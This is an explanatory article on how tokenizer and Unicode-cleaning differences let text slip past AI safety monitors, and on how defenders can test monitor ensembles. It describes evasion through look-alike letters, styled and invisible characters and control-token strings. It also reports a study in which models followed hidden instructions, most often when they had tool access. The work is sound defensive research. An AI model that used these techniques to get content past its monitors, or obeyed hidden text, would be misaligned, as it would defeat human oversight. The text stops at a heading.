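# Tokenizer Differences Among AI Monitors: A Weakness and a Source of Diversity

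## How text reaches a model, and what a monitor does with it

A monitor is a model or classifier that reads text or actions and scores how suspicious they are. Companies that run a language model often use monitors to check what users type, what documents the model retrieves and what it writes. The model being checked is called the monitored model. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two published monitors.

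A monitor and the model it monitors each have a tokenizer, a program that turns text into tokens. A token is a piece of text (a word, part of a word, a character or a byte) that the model receives as one numbered unit. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore receive quite different input from the same message. This seldom matters much for ordinary English prose, but a stray accent, an invisible character or a letter from another alphabet can determine whether a monitor recognizes a word.

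### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) look the same in most fonts.

To save or send text, software then turns code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, usually with a scheme called UTF-8. Plain English letters take one byte each. Cyrillic letters take two, as *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) points out, and so do most Latin letters with accents. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) prints the bytes of some Cyrillic words, in which а is the pair D0 B0. The Latin a looks identical on the screen but is the single byte 61, so the two letters have no byte in common.

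### Normalization

Some characters have two encodings. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Don't Touch My Diacritics*, give the example of é, which can be either a single code point (U+00E9) or a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301). Ordinary string comparison treats the two as unequal. Real text can mix both encodings without anybody intending it. In one corpus that *Data interference* (2025) examines, software without normalization listed the same item twice, with 11 occurrences in the two-part encoding and 256 in the single-code-point encoding.

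Normalization rewrites such variants into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms, of which two come up most often with tokenizers. NFC composes characters where it can, so e plus a combining accent becomes the single é. It only merges sequences that represent the same character and should look the same. NFKC does all this and also folds together variants that may look different: the single character "ﬁ", a typographer's ligature, becomes f and i, and a superscript 5 becomes an ordinary 5. The Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly, because some of those distinctions carry meaning. (The other two forms, NFD and NFKD, leave letters and accents apart.)

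Neither NFC nor NFKC turns a Cyrillic о into a Latin o. To Unicode they are different characters that happen to look alike.

Consistent encoding helps even when there is no attack. Gorman and Pinter applied NFKC to both the training and test text of a Hindi collection with mixed encodings. A grammatical parser's score rose from 87.09 to 87.38, a small gain that took almost no effort.

Tokenizers differ a lot in how much of this cleaning they do. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers, and listed how each tokenizer processes text. GPT-2, Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o apply no Unicode normalization, Qwen-3 and Aya apply NFC, and the multilingual model XGLM applies NFKC. Most of the fourteen tokenizers keep zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen, but XGLM and mBERT (a multilingual version of Google's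 BERT) remove or replace them.

Other cleaning steps go further than Unicode normalization. Hugging Face's *Components*, the documentation of a widely used tokenizer library, lists lowercasing and accent stripping, such as changing é to e, among the steps a developer can add. Such steps are one reason a tokenizer can permanently lose information. *TokEval* (2026) explains that converting tokens back into text may not reproduce the original.

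### Cutting the text

After any cleaning, the tokenizer makes a rough first split by fixed rules, a step called pre-tokenization. BERT's rules split at spaces and punctuation. GPT-2's also split where letters meet digits, and GPT-4's cut long numbers into groups of three digits. In most tokenizers no token can cross these boundaries, so "New York" cannot become one token however often it occurs.

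Segmentation then cuts each chunk into entries of a fixed vocabulary. Developers build that vocabulary beforehand from a body of training text, usually by one of three methods. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains these methods with a toy text that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. Here u and g appear together 20 times, so "ug" enters the vocabulary first, followed by "un", with 16 occurrences. Merging continues until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. To split new text into tokens, BPE applies the merges in the order it learned them.

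WordPiece, used by the BERT family, also builds its vocabulary by merging smaller pieces, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's frequency by the product of its parts' frequencies. The score for u and g is 20 / (36 × 20), or about 0.028, and the score for g and s is 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05. WordPiece therefore merges "gs" first, although BPE would rank that pair much lower. To split a new word, WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this step on what remains. The prefix ## marks a piece that continues a word.

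Unigram works in the other direction, starting with a large set of candidate pieces and shrinking it. It gives each piece a probability and, in each round, removes the pieces whose loss least reduces the probability of the training text. A word can usually be split in several ways ("hugs" as hug + s, or h + ug + s), and Unigram chooses the split whose pieces' probabilities have the highest product.

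Different methods thus produce different vocabularies from the same training text, and could split the same text differently even with the same vocabulary. Tokenizers on the market may vary less than the list of methods suggests. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o200k_base, the Llama 3 tokenizer and Mistral's Tekken are all variants of byte-level BPE and differ mainly in their pre-tokenization, vocabulary size and training text.

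### Characters the vocabulary lacks

No vocabulary built from characters can hold all of Unicode, so each tokenizer needs a way to handle characters it has no entry for. One way is the unknown token, a single placeholder for anything unfamiliar, including whole words. Altıntaş and colleagues show that mBERT replaced the Turkish word "ineğin" (the cow's) with its unknown token, but split "inekin", a misspelling without the ğ, into in + ##ekin. A monitor with such a tokenizer would receive no information about the replaced word except that a word was there.

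A tokenizer can instead fall back on bytes. If its vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 byte values, it can represent any character as a sequence of byte tokens without losing information. Hugging Face's library offers both an unknown token and byte fallback as settings of its BPE model. Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 introduced, builds its whole vocabulary from bytes. GPT-2's 50,257 entries consist of 256 byte values, 50,000 merged tokens and one special token.

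Byte-level tokenization preserves the information in a text but doesn't always make it easy to use, because a character that the merges never assembled is split into several tokens. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives an example in which the tokenizer of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, splits the Ukrainian letter ґ into two raw-byte tokens in the middle of a word. Neither token means anything by itself, so the model can interpret the letter only if it has learned from other text what the two represent together.

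Byte-level models such as Google's ByT5 use no learned merges. Each byte is a token, and the vocabulary has just 259 entries. These models can encode any word, which mBERT cannot always do, but their sequences are long. Across five languages, ByT5 averaged 5.79 tokens per word, compared with 1.54 for mBERT.

### Token numbers and embeddings

Each vocabulary entry has a number, and the tokenizer passes on only these numbers. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) gives examples from GPT-2, where "a" is 64, "aa" is 7252 and "aaaa" is 24794. The sequence 7252, 7252 also decodes to "aaaa", as do several others, but GPT-2's tokenizer always produces 24794 for that text, so 24794 is its canonical tokenization. Retokenization means representing the same text with a different valid sequence from the same vocabulary.

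The model uses each number to look up a row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training to help predict text. The number 24794 doesn't show that its token consists of four a's or is related to token 64, so the model can learn about spelling only from the contexts in which tokens appear.

### One word through three tokenizers

Tokenizers can split the same word very differently. The table shows how "doctor" is split by BERT's "uncased" tokenizer (WordPiece), GPT-2's (byte-level BPE) and ByT5's (bytes). In the second row, the second o is replaced by an accented ó (the single code point U+00F3), and in the third by a Cyrillic о. Dots separate tokens, and the table omits the space that GPT-2 attaches to the front of a word in running text.

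| Spelling | BERT uncased | GPT-2 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctor | doctor | d · o · c · t · o · r |
| doctór | doctor | doct · ó · r | d · o · c · t · C3 · B3 · r |
| doctоr (Cyrillic о) | doc · ##t · ##о · ##r | doct · о · r | d · o · c · t · D0 · BE · r |

The plain row agrees with what Altıntaş and colleagues print for GPT-2 and ByT5. The rest follows from the documented rules. According to Microsoft's model page *bert base uncased*, the tokenizer lowercases text before it applies WordPiece, and Gorman and Pinter note that the original uncased models also trained on text without accents. The ó therefore becomes an o before WordPiece splits the word, and BERT receives the same tokens as for the plain word. The Cyrillic letter has no accent to strip, so it stays in the word. The word then doesn't match the entry "doctor", and WordPiece splits it into the longest pieces that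 match its vocabulary.

GPT-2 does no such cleaning, so both changes break up the word. Altıntaş and colleagues show that it splits the typo "doctro" into doct and ro, so doct is in its vocabulary. The ó and the Cyrillic о each have a two-byte entry there too. In ByT5, either change replaces one token with two and leaves the other five unchanged. If the ó were instead written as two code points, a plain o and a combining accent, ByT5 would produce eight tokens because the accent adds two bytes. BERT's cleaning would still produce "doctor".

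The altered cells for BERT and GPT-2 were derived by hand, and anyone choosing a monitor should produce such a table by running the exact tokenizer versions in use. Documentation can be misleading. Altıntaş and colleagues list XGLM as falling back on bytes, yet describe it using unknown tokens for an emoji. They also mention that Google's paper calls the Gemma-2 tokenizer Unigram, while the Hugging Face implementation specifies BPE.

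### Tokens that a model hardly knows

A tokenizer can work correctly and still produce a token that the model cannot use. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced this to the fact that developers usually build the tokenizer first, on a smaller body of text, and later train the model on a different one. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text. The title refers to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that had made earlier models behave strangely.

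In many models, a token's input embedding gets an informative update only when the token occurs in the training text. If the token never occurs, its embedding stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Land and Bartolo used this to find tokens that might be under-trained. They ranked tokens by the length of the input embedding or, in models that share one table between input and output, by closeness to the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each token in the top 2%. A token counted as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% chance even when the prompt made it the obvious next word. Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained by this test.

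Their counts also show that models with the same tokenizer can have different weak spots. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B share a tokenizer, but 10 of 993 suspect tokens failed in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, and 178 of 993 failed in OLMo. Somebody assembling monitors may therefore get some diversity even from two that share a tokenizer, but can't assume that a model handles text well because its vendor reused a well-tested tokenizer.

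*From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three coding models and found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2. It attributes this to tokenizers overfitting to large code repositories. *MUTANT* (2025) found that a tokenizer that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens than an ordinary BPE tokenizer of similar size.

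The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whole vocabularies by asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. A token failed if the model got any of these tasks wrong, and 17.17% of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B failed. These rates are higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the tests are different. In *GlitchPatch*, a token can fail because the model miscounts its letters, even if the model understands the word.

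To repair the failures, they left the model unchanged and replaced each bad token with another split of the same text, chosen by trial from the tokens that had passed. This fixed an average of 85.10% of the failures across ten models, so a model could usually handle the same text when it was split differently. For example, one model took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts, but correctly described a library of icons when a space was added in the middle. A monitor built on a language model can have similar gaps, which will occur where its own training text was sparse.

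### What a monitor gets wrong

A monitor usually flags any item that scores above a threshold and passes any item that scores below it. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If a tester gives a monitor 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, the miss rate is the share of those 100 that it passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of the other 900 that it flags.

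| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The miss rate is 10 / 100, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 18 / 900, or 2%. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Harmful messages are normally much rarer in use than in a test, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. On a service with a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, this monitor would catch 90 and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

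An ensemble is a group of monitors whose scores or verdicts a defender combines. If two monitors have the error rates above, and the ensemble flags a message whenever either of them does, it will raise between 18 and 36 false alarms on the 900 harmless messages. It will miss between 0 and 10 of the 100 harmful ones, with 10 misses if both monitors pass the same messages and none if they never do. The exact totals depend on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes, which can't be calculated from their individual error rates.

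Tokenizer differences might help keep monitors from making those mistakes on the same text, but they might also cause mistakes that no monitor would otherwise make. They help an attacker if an altered word reaches a monitor as an unknown token while the monitored model can still interpret it. But they help the defender if a second monitor receives the word in pieces it can use, or if the defender can detect the tampering from the gap between the two monitors' scores.

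## Measuring how candidate monitors react to unusual characters

A tokenizer's settings show how an altered word will reach a monitor, but not whether the monitor will still recognize it. Token statistics can mislead too, including the commonly used unknown-token rate, which is the share of a text's tokens that are the unknown token. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) explains that this check can't work on a tokenizer that falls back on bytes, because such a tokenizer never produces an unknown token. The tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small language model, has a rate of 0.0% on Odia, an Indian language with its own script, although 93.6% of the tokens it produces for Odia carry no lexical content.

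So the tester has to run the monitor. The usual method is to collect items with known correct verdicts, make an altered copy of each, and give the monitor both. Both versions mean the same thing to a reader, so a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the alteration.

### Relative drop

Relative drop summarizes the result as a share of the accuracy that a model started with:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

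If a monitor judges 90% of clean items correctly and 72% of altered ones, its relative drop is (0.90 − 0.72) / 0.90, or 0.20. A negative value means the monitor did better on the altered items.

Dividing the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy makes it easier to compare models of different ability, but it can make a weak model look better than it is. Suppose one monitor catches 95 of 100 harmful messages when they are clean and 76 when they are altered, while another catches 60 and 54. The second has a smaller relative drop, 0.10 compared with 0.20, but it misses 46 altered messages while the first misses 24. Anyone choosing between them needs the miss rate on altered messages as well as the relative drop.

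### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Two monitors on the market usually differ in size, architecture and training text as well as tokenizer, so comparing them can't show how much the tokenizer contributes. The fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained avoid this problem because they all have the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two tokenizers shared an entry, its embedding started from the same values in both models. The tokenizers came from existing models, so "Llama-3.2" in these results means a small research model with Llama-3.2's tokenizer, not Meta's own model.

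The test has 4,941 items, most of them derived from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week. Native speakers translated these into the other four languages and wrote altered versions that imitate what happens to real text. Some imitate a Turkish speaker typing on an English keyboard, and others contain look-alike letters or stray invisible characters. English has 1,180 items, Italian 1,088, Farsi 747, Turkish 638 and Chinese 485, and the remaining 803 cover arithmetic and science. The questions are deliberately easy because the effect of an alteration can be measured only if the model gets the clean version right.

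Average relative drops ran from 0.17 to 0.27. The table gives eight of the fourteen models.

| Tokenizer | Segmentation | Unicode normalization | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Drop on styled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own method | NFD | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | Unigram | NFKC | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | bytes | none | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | none | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
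| GPT-4o | BPE | none | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | none | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3 | BPE | NFC | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Tekken | BPE | none | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order. ByT5 has 259 entries and XGLM about 256,000, yet both have an average drop of 0.22. TokenMonster, which has the smallest drop, has 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. It looks ahead before splitting text and limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency makes it robust.

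However, TokenMonster also has the lowest clean accuracy, so its relative drop makes it look better on altered questions than it is. Multiplying the averages suggests that it answers roughly 63% of them correctly. The same rough calculation gives 64% for Llama-3.2, whose relative drop is much larger.

The smaller differences in the table may also be partly chance. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained the Llama-3.2 model from two other random starting points, the three versions averaged 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Thirteen of the fourteen tokenizers fall between 0.22 and 0.27. Most of the differences between tokenizers were statistically significant in tests on the individual questions, but those tests compare one training run per tokenizer, so they can't show that the order would stay the same after retraining.

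The amount of training text is another possible explanation. A fixed number of tokens covers less text if the tokens are short, so ByT5 trained on 100 GB and XGLM on 477 GB. To check this, the team retrained four of the models on identical text. Their average drops then ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 before, so the amount of text seems to have mattered little.

### Cleaning mattered more than segmentation

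The largest differences appeared on styled text. Unicode contains extra sets of letters, such as circled, script and full-width ones, which people use for decoration and can read easily. Thirteen of the fourteen models dropped by 0.51 to 0.61 on this text, and XGLM by only 0.11. XGLM applies NFKC, which turns most of these letters into ordinary ones before segmentation.

The thirteen tokenizers that failed include ones based on BPE, WordPiece, raw bytes and TokenMonster's method. On this evidence, a BPE monitor, a WordPiece monitor and a byte-level monitor in the same ensemble could all fail on the same styled message, even though they split text differently. Replacing one of them with a monitor that cleans text differently could help more than adding a fourth segmentation method.

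XGLM's segmentation also differs from that of most of the other models, but the detailed results suggest that NFKC explains its smaller drop on styled text. NFKC apparently protected it only against the changes that NFKC reverses. On six kinds of styling that NFKC reverses, XGLM's average drop was 0.09, while the other models' were 0.58 to 0.67. On a second group of styles, most of which NFKC leaves unchanged, XGLM had the largest average drop of all fourteen models, at 0.53. Without the styled-text column, its overall average would be 0.23, about the same as Llama-3.2's and Qwen-3's.

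Reactions also varied by language. Look-alike letters in English caused an average drop of 0.11, with individual models ranging from 0.03 to 0.28. Invisible characters caused an average drop of 0.24 in Farsi and almost no change in Chinese. Farsi normally uses some invisible characters to control how letters join, and Altıntaş and colleagues think this makes its words easier to disrupt. A single figure for invisible characters across both languages would have made Qwen-3's drop of 0.38 in Farsi hard to see.

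A defender also can't predict these results from a list of cleaning steps. Two of the tokenizers, mBERT and XGLM, remove or replace invisible characters. In Farsi, mBERT had the smallest drop, 0.09, but XGLM's drop of 0.19 was slightly larger than that of BLOOM, which keeps these characters.

Models sometimes fail even when the text is tokenized normally. Changing "week" to "weak" in the question about the number of days made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, though both spellings are single tokens. The figures for individual classes are also coarse, because each language has only 40 questions. One more wrong answer lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 0.03 may come from a single question.

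### Larger models

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama-3.2 version with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Clean accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 with size, but the average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. On typing errors and similar noise in English, the drop was 0.20 for the smallest model and 0.09 for the largest. On styled text, the largest model did no better than the smallest, with a drop of 0.60 against 0.57.

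They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size or training. That seems too strong for models with full-scale training, which they also tested. On styled text, the small research model with the Qwen3 tokenizer dropped by 0.57, while Alibaba's own Qwen3 models, which use the same tokenizer, dropped by 0.50 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.30 at 8 billion. With more parameters and far more training text, a model can apparently learn to read some styled letters without help from its tokenizer. Even so, styled text remained the hardest category for the outside models, with an average drop of 0.46.

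Relative drop can mislead because an alteration can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. In the same multilingual comparison, an XGLM model with 564 million parameters had the smallest average drop of the outside models, 0.09. But it answered only half of the clean questions correctly, and in Farsi only a quarter, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

These models are base models, which have learned only to continue text, and they chose between short answers to trivia questions rather than acting as monitors. The results are good evidence that a tokenizer can change how a model reacts to unusual characters, but they only weakly indicate which commercial monitor will react worst. A defender would have to test that directly.

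### Word noise and character noise

A tester also has to decide which type of alteration to use, and some types hardly distinguish one model from another. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared word noise, which removes whole words at random, with character noise, which replaces random characters. The study tested 18 language models from nine families and 9 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. Many classifiers use embedding models to represent text, and a monitor might do the same.

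For the embedding models, the researchers measured how well the similarity between two sentences' embeddings matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. For the language models, they measured how much the noise changed the predicted probabilities of the next token. To measure how much the models differed, they divided the standard deviation across models by the mean and averaged the result over noise levels.

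| | Word noise | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| 9 embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score when a tenth of the words were removed, but 51% to 63% when a tenth of the characters were replaced. They were almost interchangeable under word removal, so a test that only deleted words would have missed the differences between them.

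Tao and colleagues' explanation is that removing a word leaves the tokens of the other words unchanged, but changing a single character can break up a whole word differently in each tokenizer, as happened with "doctor". At the 10% noise rate, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

Two further experiments support this. One compared CANINE, a model that reads single characters, with three models that use ordinary subword tokenizers, after giving all four the same extra training. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text and the others kept 49% to 55%, although all four did about equally well under word noise. The other experiment corrupted the same share of characters but grouped the damage into longer runs, which affected fewer words. The spread between models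 fell from 14.3% to 5.6% as the disturbance to the tokens shrank.

Models that shared a tokenizer reacted more alike. Under character noise, the spread was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but 5.6% among those with the MiniLM tokenizer and 8.6% among those with BERT's WordPiece tokenizer. These groups are small, and their members tend to have the same underlying architecture, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole difference.

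Tao and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for language models, but their figures suggest the result might differ. At the 10% rate of character noise, the change in next-token predictions ranged from 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer, it ranged from 0.266 to 0.363, about four-fifths of the full range.

The effect is smaller in language models, with a spread of 4.8% under character noise and 2.0% under word noise. Its size also depends on how each model's curve is scaled. When Tao and colleagues used another scaling, the figures were 7.0% and 5.7%, so character noise still separated the models more, but not by much.

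All this noise was random, and all the text was English. An attacker would look for changes that mislead a particular monitor, and two monitors that react similarly to random typos could react very differently to targeted changes.

### Hidden text and the limits of testing from outside

Invisible characters are another problem because they can carry text that a model can decode but a person can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models would act on such text. Each trivia question had one correct visible answer and a different hidden one, so the output showed which text the model had followed. The test collected 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models, using two kinds of hidden text. Both companies have since released newer models.

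Both OpenAI models acted more often on one kind of hidden text, while two of the three Anthropic models acted more often on the other. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted on both kinds about equally often.

Access to tools had the largest effect. Without tools, the models followed hidden text in 0.1% to 16.9% of cases, depending on the model. When they could run code, the range was 1.6% to 71.2%. The highest rates occurred only when the prompt also told the model about the hidden text. With neither tools nor such a prompt, no model followed it in more than 1.1% of cases.

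Graves suggests that tokenizers or training data could explain the difference between providers. The tokenizer explanation is plausible but untested. Graves suggests inspecting the vocabularies to test the idea, but did not do so, and outsiders can't do this for some models. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, and offer only a service that counts the tokens in a text.

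The effect of tools is the more useful result for a defender. A model that ignores hidden text when it only reads a message may decode that text once it can run code. Defenders should therefore test a monitor with tools if it will have them in deployment.

### Altering the harmless items too

Many robustness tests alter only the harmful items. A monitor that treated every unusual character as suspicious would score well on such a test, but it would also flag harmless text pasted from a badly converted document.

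Shill and Nandi (2026) show how serious this can be in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. They tested nine detectors of machine-written text. These detectors are a kind of monitor, with machine-written text in place of harmful items and human writing in place of harmless ones. Their main measure was the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

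One simple detector scored 0.752 on clean text. Its score rose to 0.996 when only the machine-written text contained added invisible characters, but was 0.576 when the human text contained them too. The detector was reacting to the invisible characters and could barely distinguish the two kinds of writing when both contained them. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human documents, it flagged 98% of human documents containing the added characters. On a second collection of texts, it flagged all 1,440.

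Across both collections, detection seemed to improve in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration when only the machine-written text was altered. It did not improve significantly in any of them when the human text was altered too. Shill and Nandi set each threshold once, on clean human text, and kept it for every later comparison. Some earlier tests used a new threshold for each kind of alteration, which hides any rise in false alarms.

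A stronger underlying model didn't protect against unusual characters. The detector Fast-DetectGPT did better on clean text with its default pair of language models than with a weaker model, but the default version flagged 99.9% of the human documents with invisible characters, while the weaker version flagged 2%. In another comparison, look-alike letters in machine-written text raised Fast-DetectGPT's score by 0.230 when it used GPT-2 and lowered it by 0.304 when it used GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, so differences in how the text is split can't explain these opposite effects.

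### Verdicts that change in both directions

Overall accuracy can also hide how unstable a monitor is. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to moderate Chinese messages in their original form and again with some characters rewritten to look similar. The alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. Accuracy on the four labels that the models could choose from fell by only 5.0 points, even though the models kept just 75.7% of their originally correct verdicts. Enough wrong verdicts must have become right to offset most of these losses.

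The flip rate measures this instability directly, as the share of items whose prediction changes when the text is altered, whether or not either prediction is correct. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports it separately for each kind of alteration. Look-alike letters flipped 5.5% of predictions, and inserted spaces flipped 10.0%. When a cleaning step ran first, the rates fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Even without cleaning, look-alike letters hardly changed the classifier's overall score, which fell from 0.496 to 0.477.

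Some models answer the same text differently on different runs. A tester should therefore run the clean items twice and subtract the flips between those runs from the flips seen with altered text.

### A procedure for testing a monitor

The test should start with harmful and harmless items that resemble the monitor's real traffic in language, subject and length. Length can matter a great deal. In Shill and Nandi's test, one detector flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

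The tester then makes altered copies of both the harmful and the harmless items, using one class of character at a time. Useful classes include accents, look-alike letters, invisible characters, styled letters and alternative encodings of the same letter. The same rules should apply to both sets, or the monitor may learn only which items look tampered with. The tester should also record whether an alteration affects the words that make a message harmful. Wang and colleagues found that altering those words did more damage than altering the text around them, even when both parts contained the same number of changeable characters.

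Native speakers should review the altered items before any monitor receives them. They can tell whether a message still means the same thing, and whether a character that looks suspicious to an outsider is normal in their language. Wang and colleagues asked two people to identify the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, and they succeeded in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. This made it unlikely that a model failed because the text had become unreadable.

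The reviewers should check the verdicts too. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 items in *SinoGlyphBench*, and their agreement was only 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team had to settle the disagreements before it could use the labels. Without that step, a tester may mistake labelling errors for monitor errors.

Each candidate should run exactly as it will in deployment, with the same tokenizer version, cleaning steps, prompt and tools, and with a threshold set beforehand on clean items. If the defender can turn off the cleaning steps, a second run without them will show how much of the protection they provide.

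The results should give the miss rate, false alarm rate and flip rate for every combination of language and character class, with the number of items behind each figure. A defender planning an ensemble should also keep every monitor's verdict on every item, because error correlation can't be calculated from totals. Error correlation is how much more often two monitors make mistakes on the same items than their error rates predict.

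### How many items are enough

A monitor that misses nothing in a small test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is p, the probability that it misses none of n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 items, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. For quick estimates, 3 divided by the number of items is close enough.

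| Altered harmful items, none missed | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on harmless items, where a defender usually needs a much lower rate.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but altered copies of one message are not. Most of the conditions in Graves's test had 90 outputs, from 30 questions asked three times each. If a model always gave the same answer to a repeated question, there would be only 30 independent trials, and a result of zero would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate instead of 3.3%. A tester with many versions of each message should count the original messages or use a statistical method that groups the versions of each message.

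The numbers also apply separately to each combination of language and character class. Five languages and six classes make 30 combinations, so 300 harmful items for each would take 9,000 altered messages, plus the harmless ones. Few teams can have native speakers review that many. A team can reasonably start with the languages that make up most of the traffic and the classes that the monitor's cleaning doesn't cover, as long as it reports which combinations it didn't test.

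Even a large test puts an upper bound on a monitor's miss rate only for alterations like the ones tested. A monitor that catches all 3,000 randomly altered messages in a test could still miss most messages that an attacker has altered specifically to evade it.

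## Keeping the monitor and the monitored model from reading different text

An altered word is dangerous when the monitored model recovers its original meaning and the monitor does not. A model that misreads the word as badly as the monitor does usually can't act on it.

### Defining the mismatch

Each model applies its own cleaning and its own tokenizer to a text x:

monitor's input = T₁(C₁(x))

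monitored model's input = T₂(C₂(x))

When the monitor and the monitored model use different tokenizers, their token sequences will differ for nearly every message, so a tester has to compare their reactions instead. Let x be a harmful text and x′ an altered copy. The mismatch has caused a miss if the monitor flags x but passes x′, and the monitored model responds to x′ as it would to x.

The monitor's miss rate alone doesn't show how often the monitor passes an altered message that the monitored model can still act on. Suppose a monitor flags all of 200 clean messages but passes 60 of their 200 altered copies, a miss rate of 30%, and the model can act on 150 of the copies. Depending on the overlap, the monitor passed between 10 and 60 of those 150, so its miss rate on copies the model can act on is between 7% and 40%.

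The monitored model may not be the last reader either. An email assistant that can't interpret an altered sentence might still forward it to someone who can. The defender should then count the message as understood if any person or system downstream can act on it.

### How the two readings come apart

Some tokenizers delete zero-width characters and others keep them, so a monitor and the model it monitors can receive different text. If only the monitor's tokenizer deletes invisible characters, the monitor never receives hidden text that the model might decode. If only the model's tokenizer deletes them, the model receives an intact word while the monitor receives the same word with invisible characters inside it.

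Another cause is that a word can break into pieces that were rare in the monitor's training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three models that developers often adapt into classifiers. Look-alike letters multiplied the number of tokens by 3.40 for BERT, 4.00 for RoBERTa and 4.12 for DeBERTa without producing any unknown tokens, so the text was fragmented but not lost. *TokenBreak* (2025) found that a similar weakness depended on the classifier's tokenizer family, affecting BPE and WordPiece but not Unigram.

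That result doesn't make Unigram monitors safe in general, because DeBERTa's current version uses a Unigram tokenizer and had the largest increase of the three. Extra tokens can also push text past a monitor's input limit. Mady and colleagues' detector accepts at most 512 tokens, so if look-alike letters quadrupled the token count of a document that had just fit, the detector could read only about a quarter of it.

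The remaining cause involves control tokens, the reserved tokens that mark where a user's turn begins or where a tool's result ends. The model's chat template inserts them, but the tokenizer may also produce one when its written form appears in a user's message. A monitor from another model family has different control tokens, so it could receive that text as odd punctuation while the monitored model receives a token marking a change of speaker.

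### The same problem in network security

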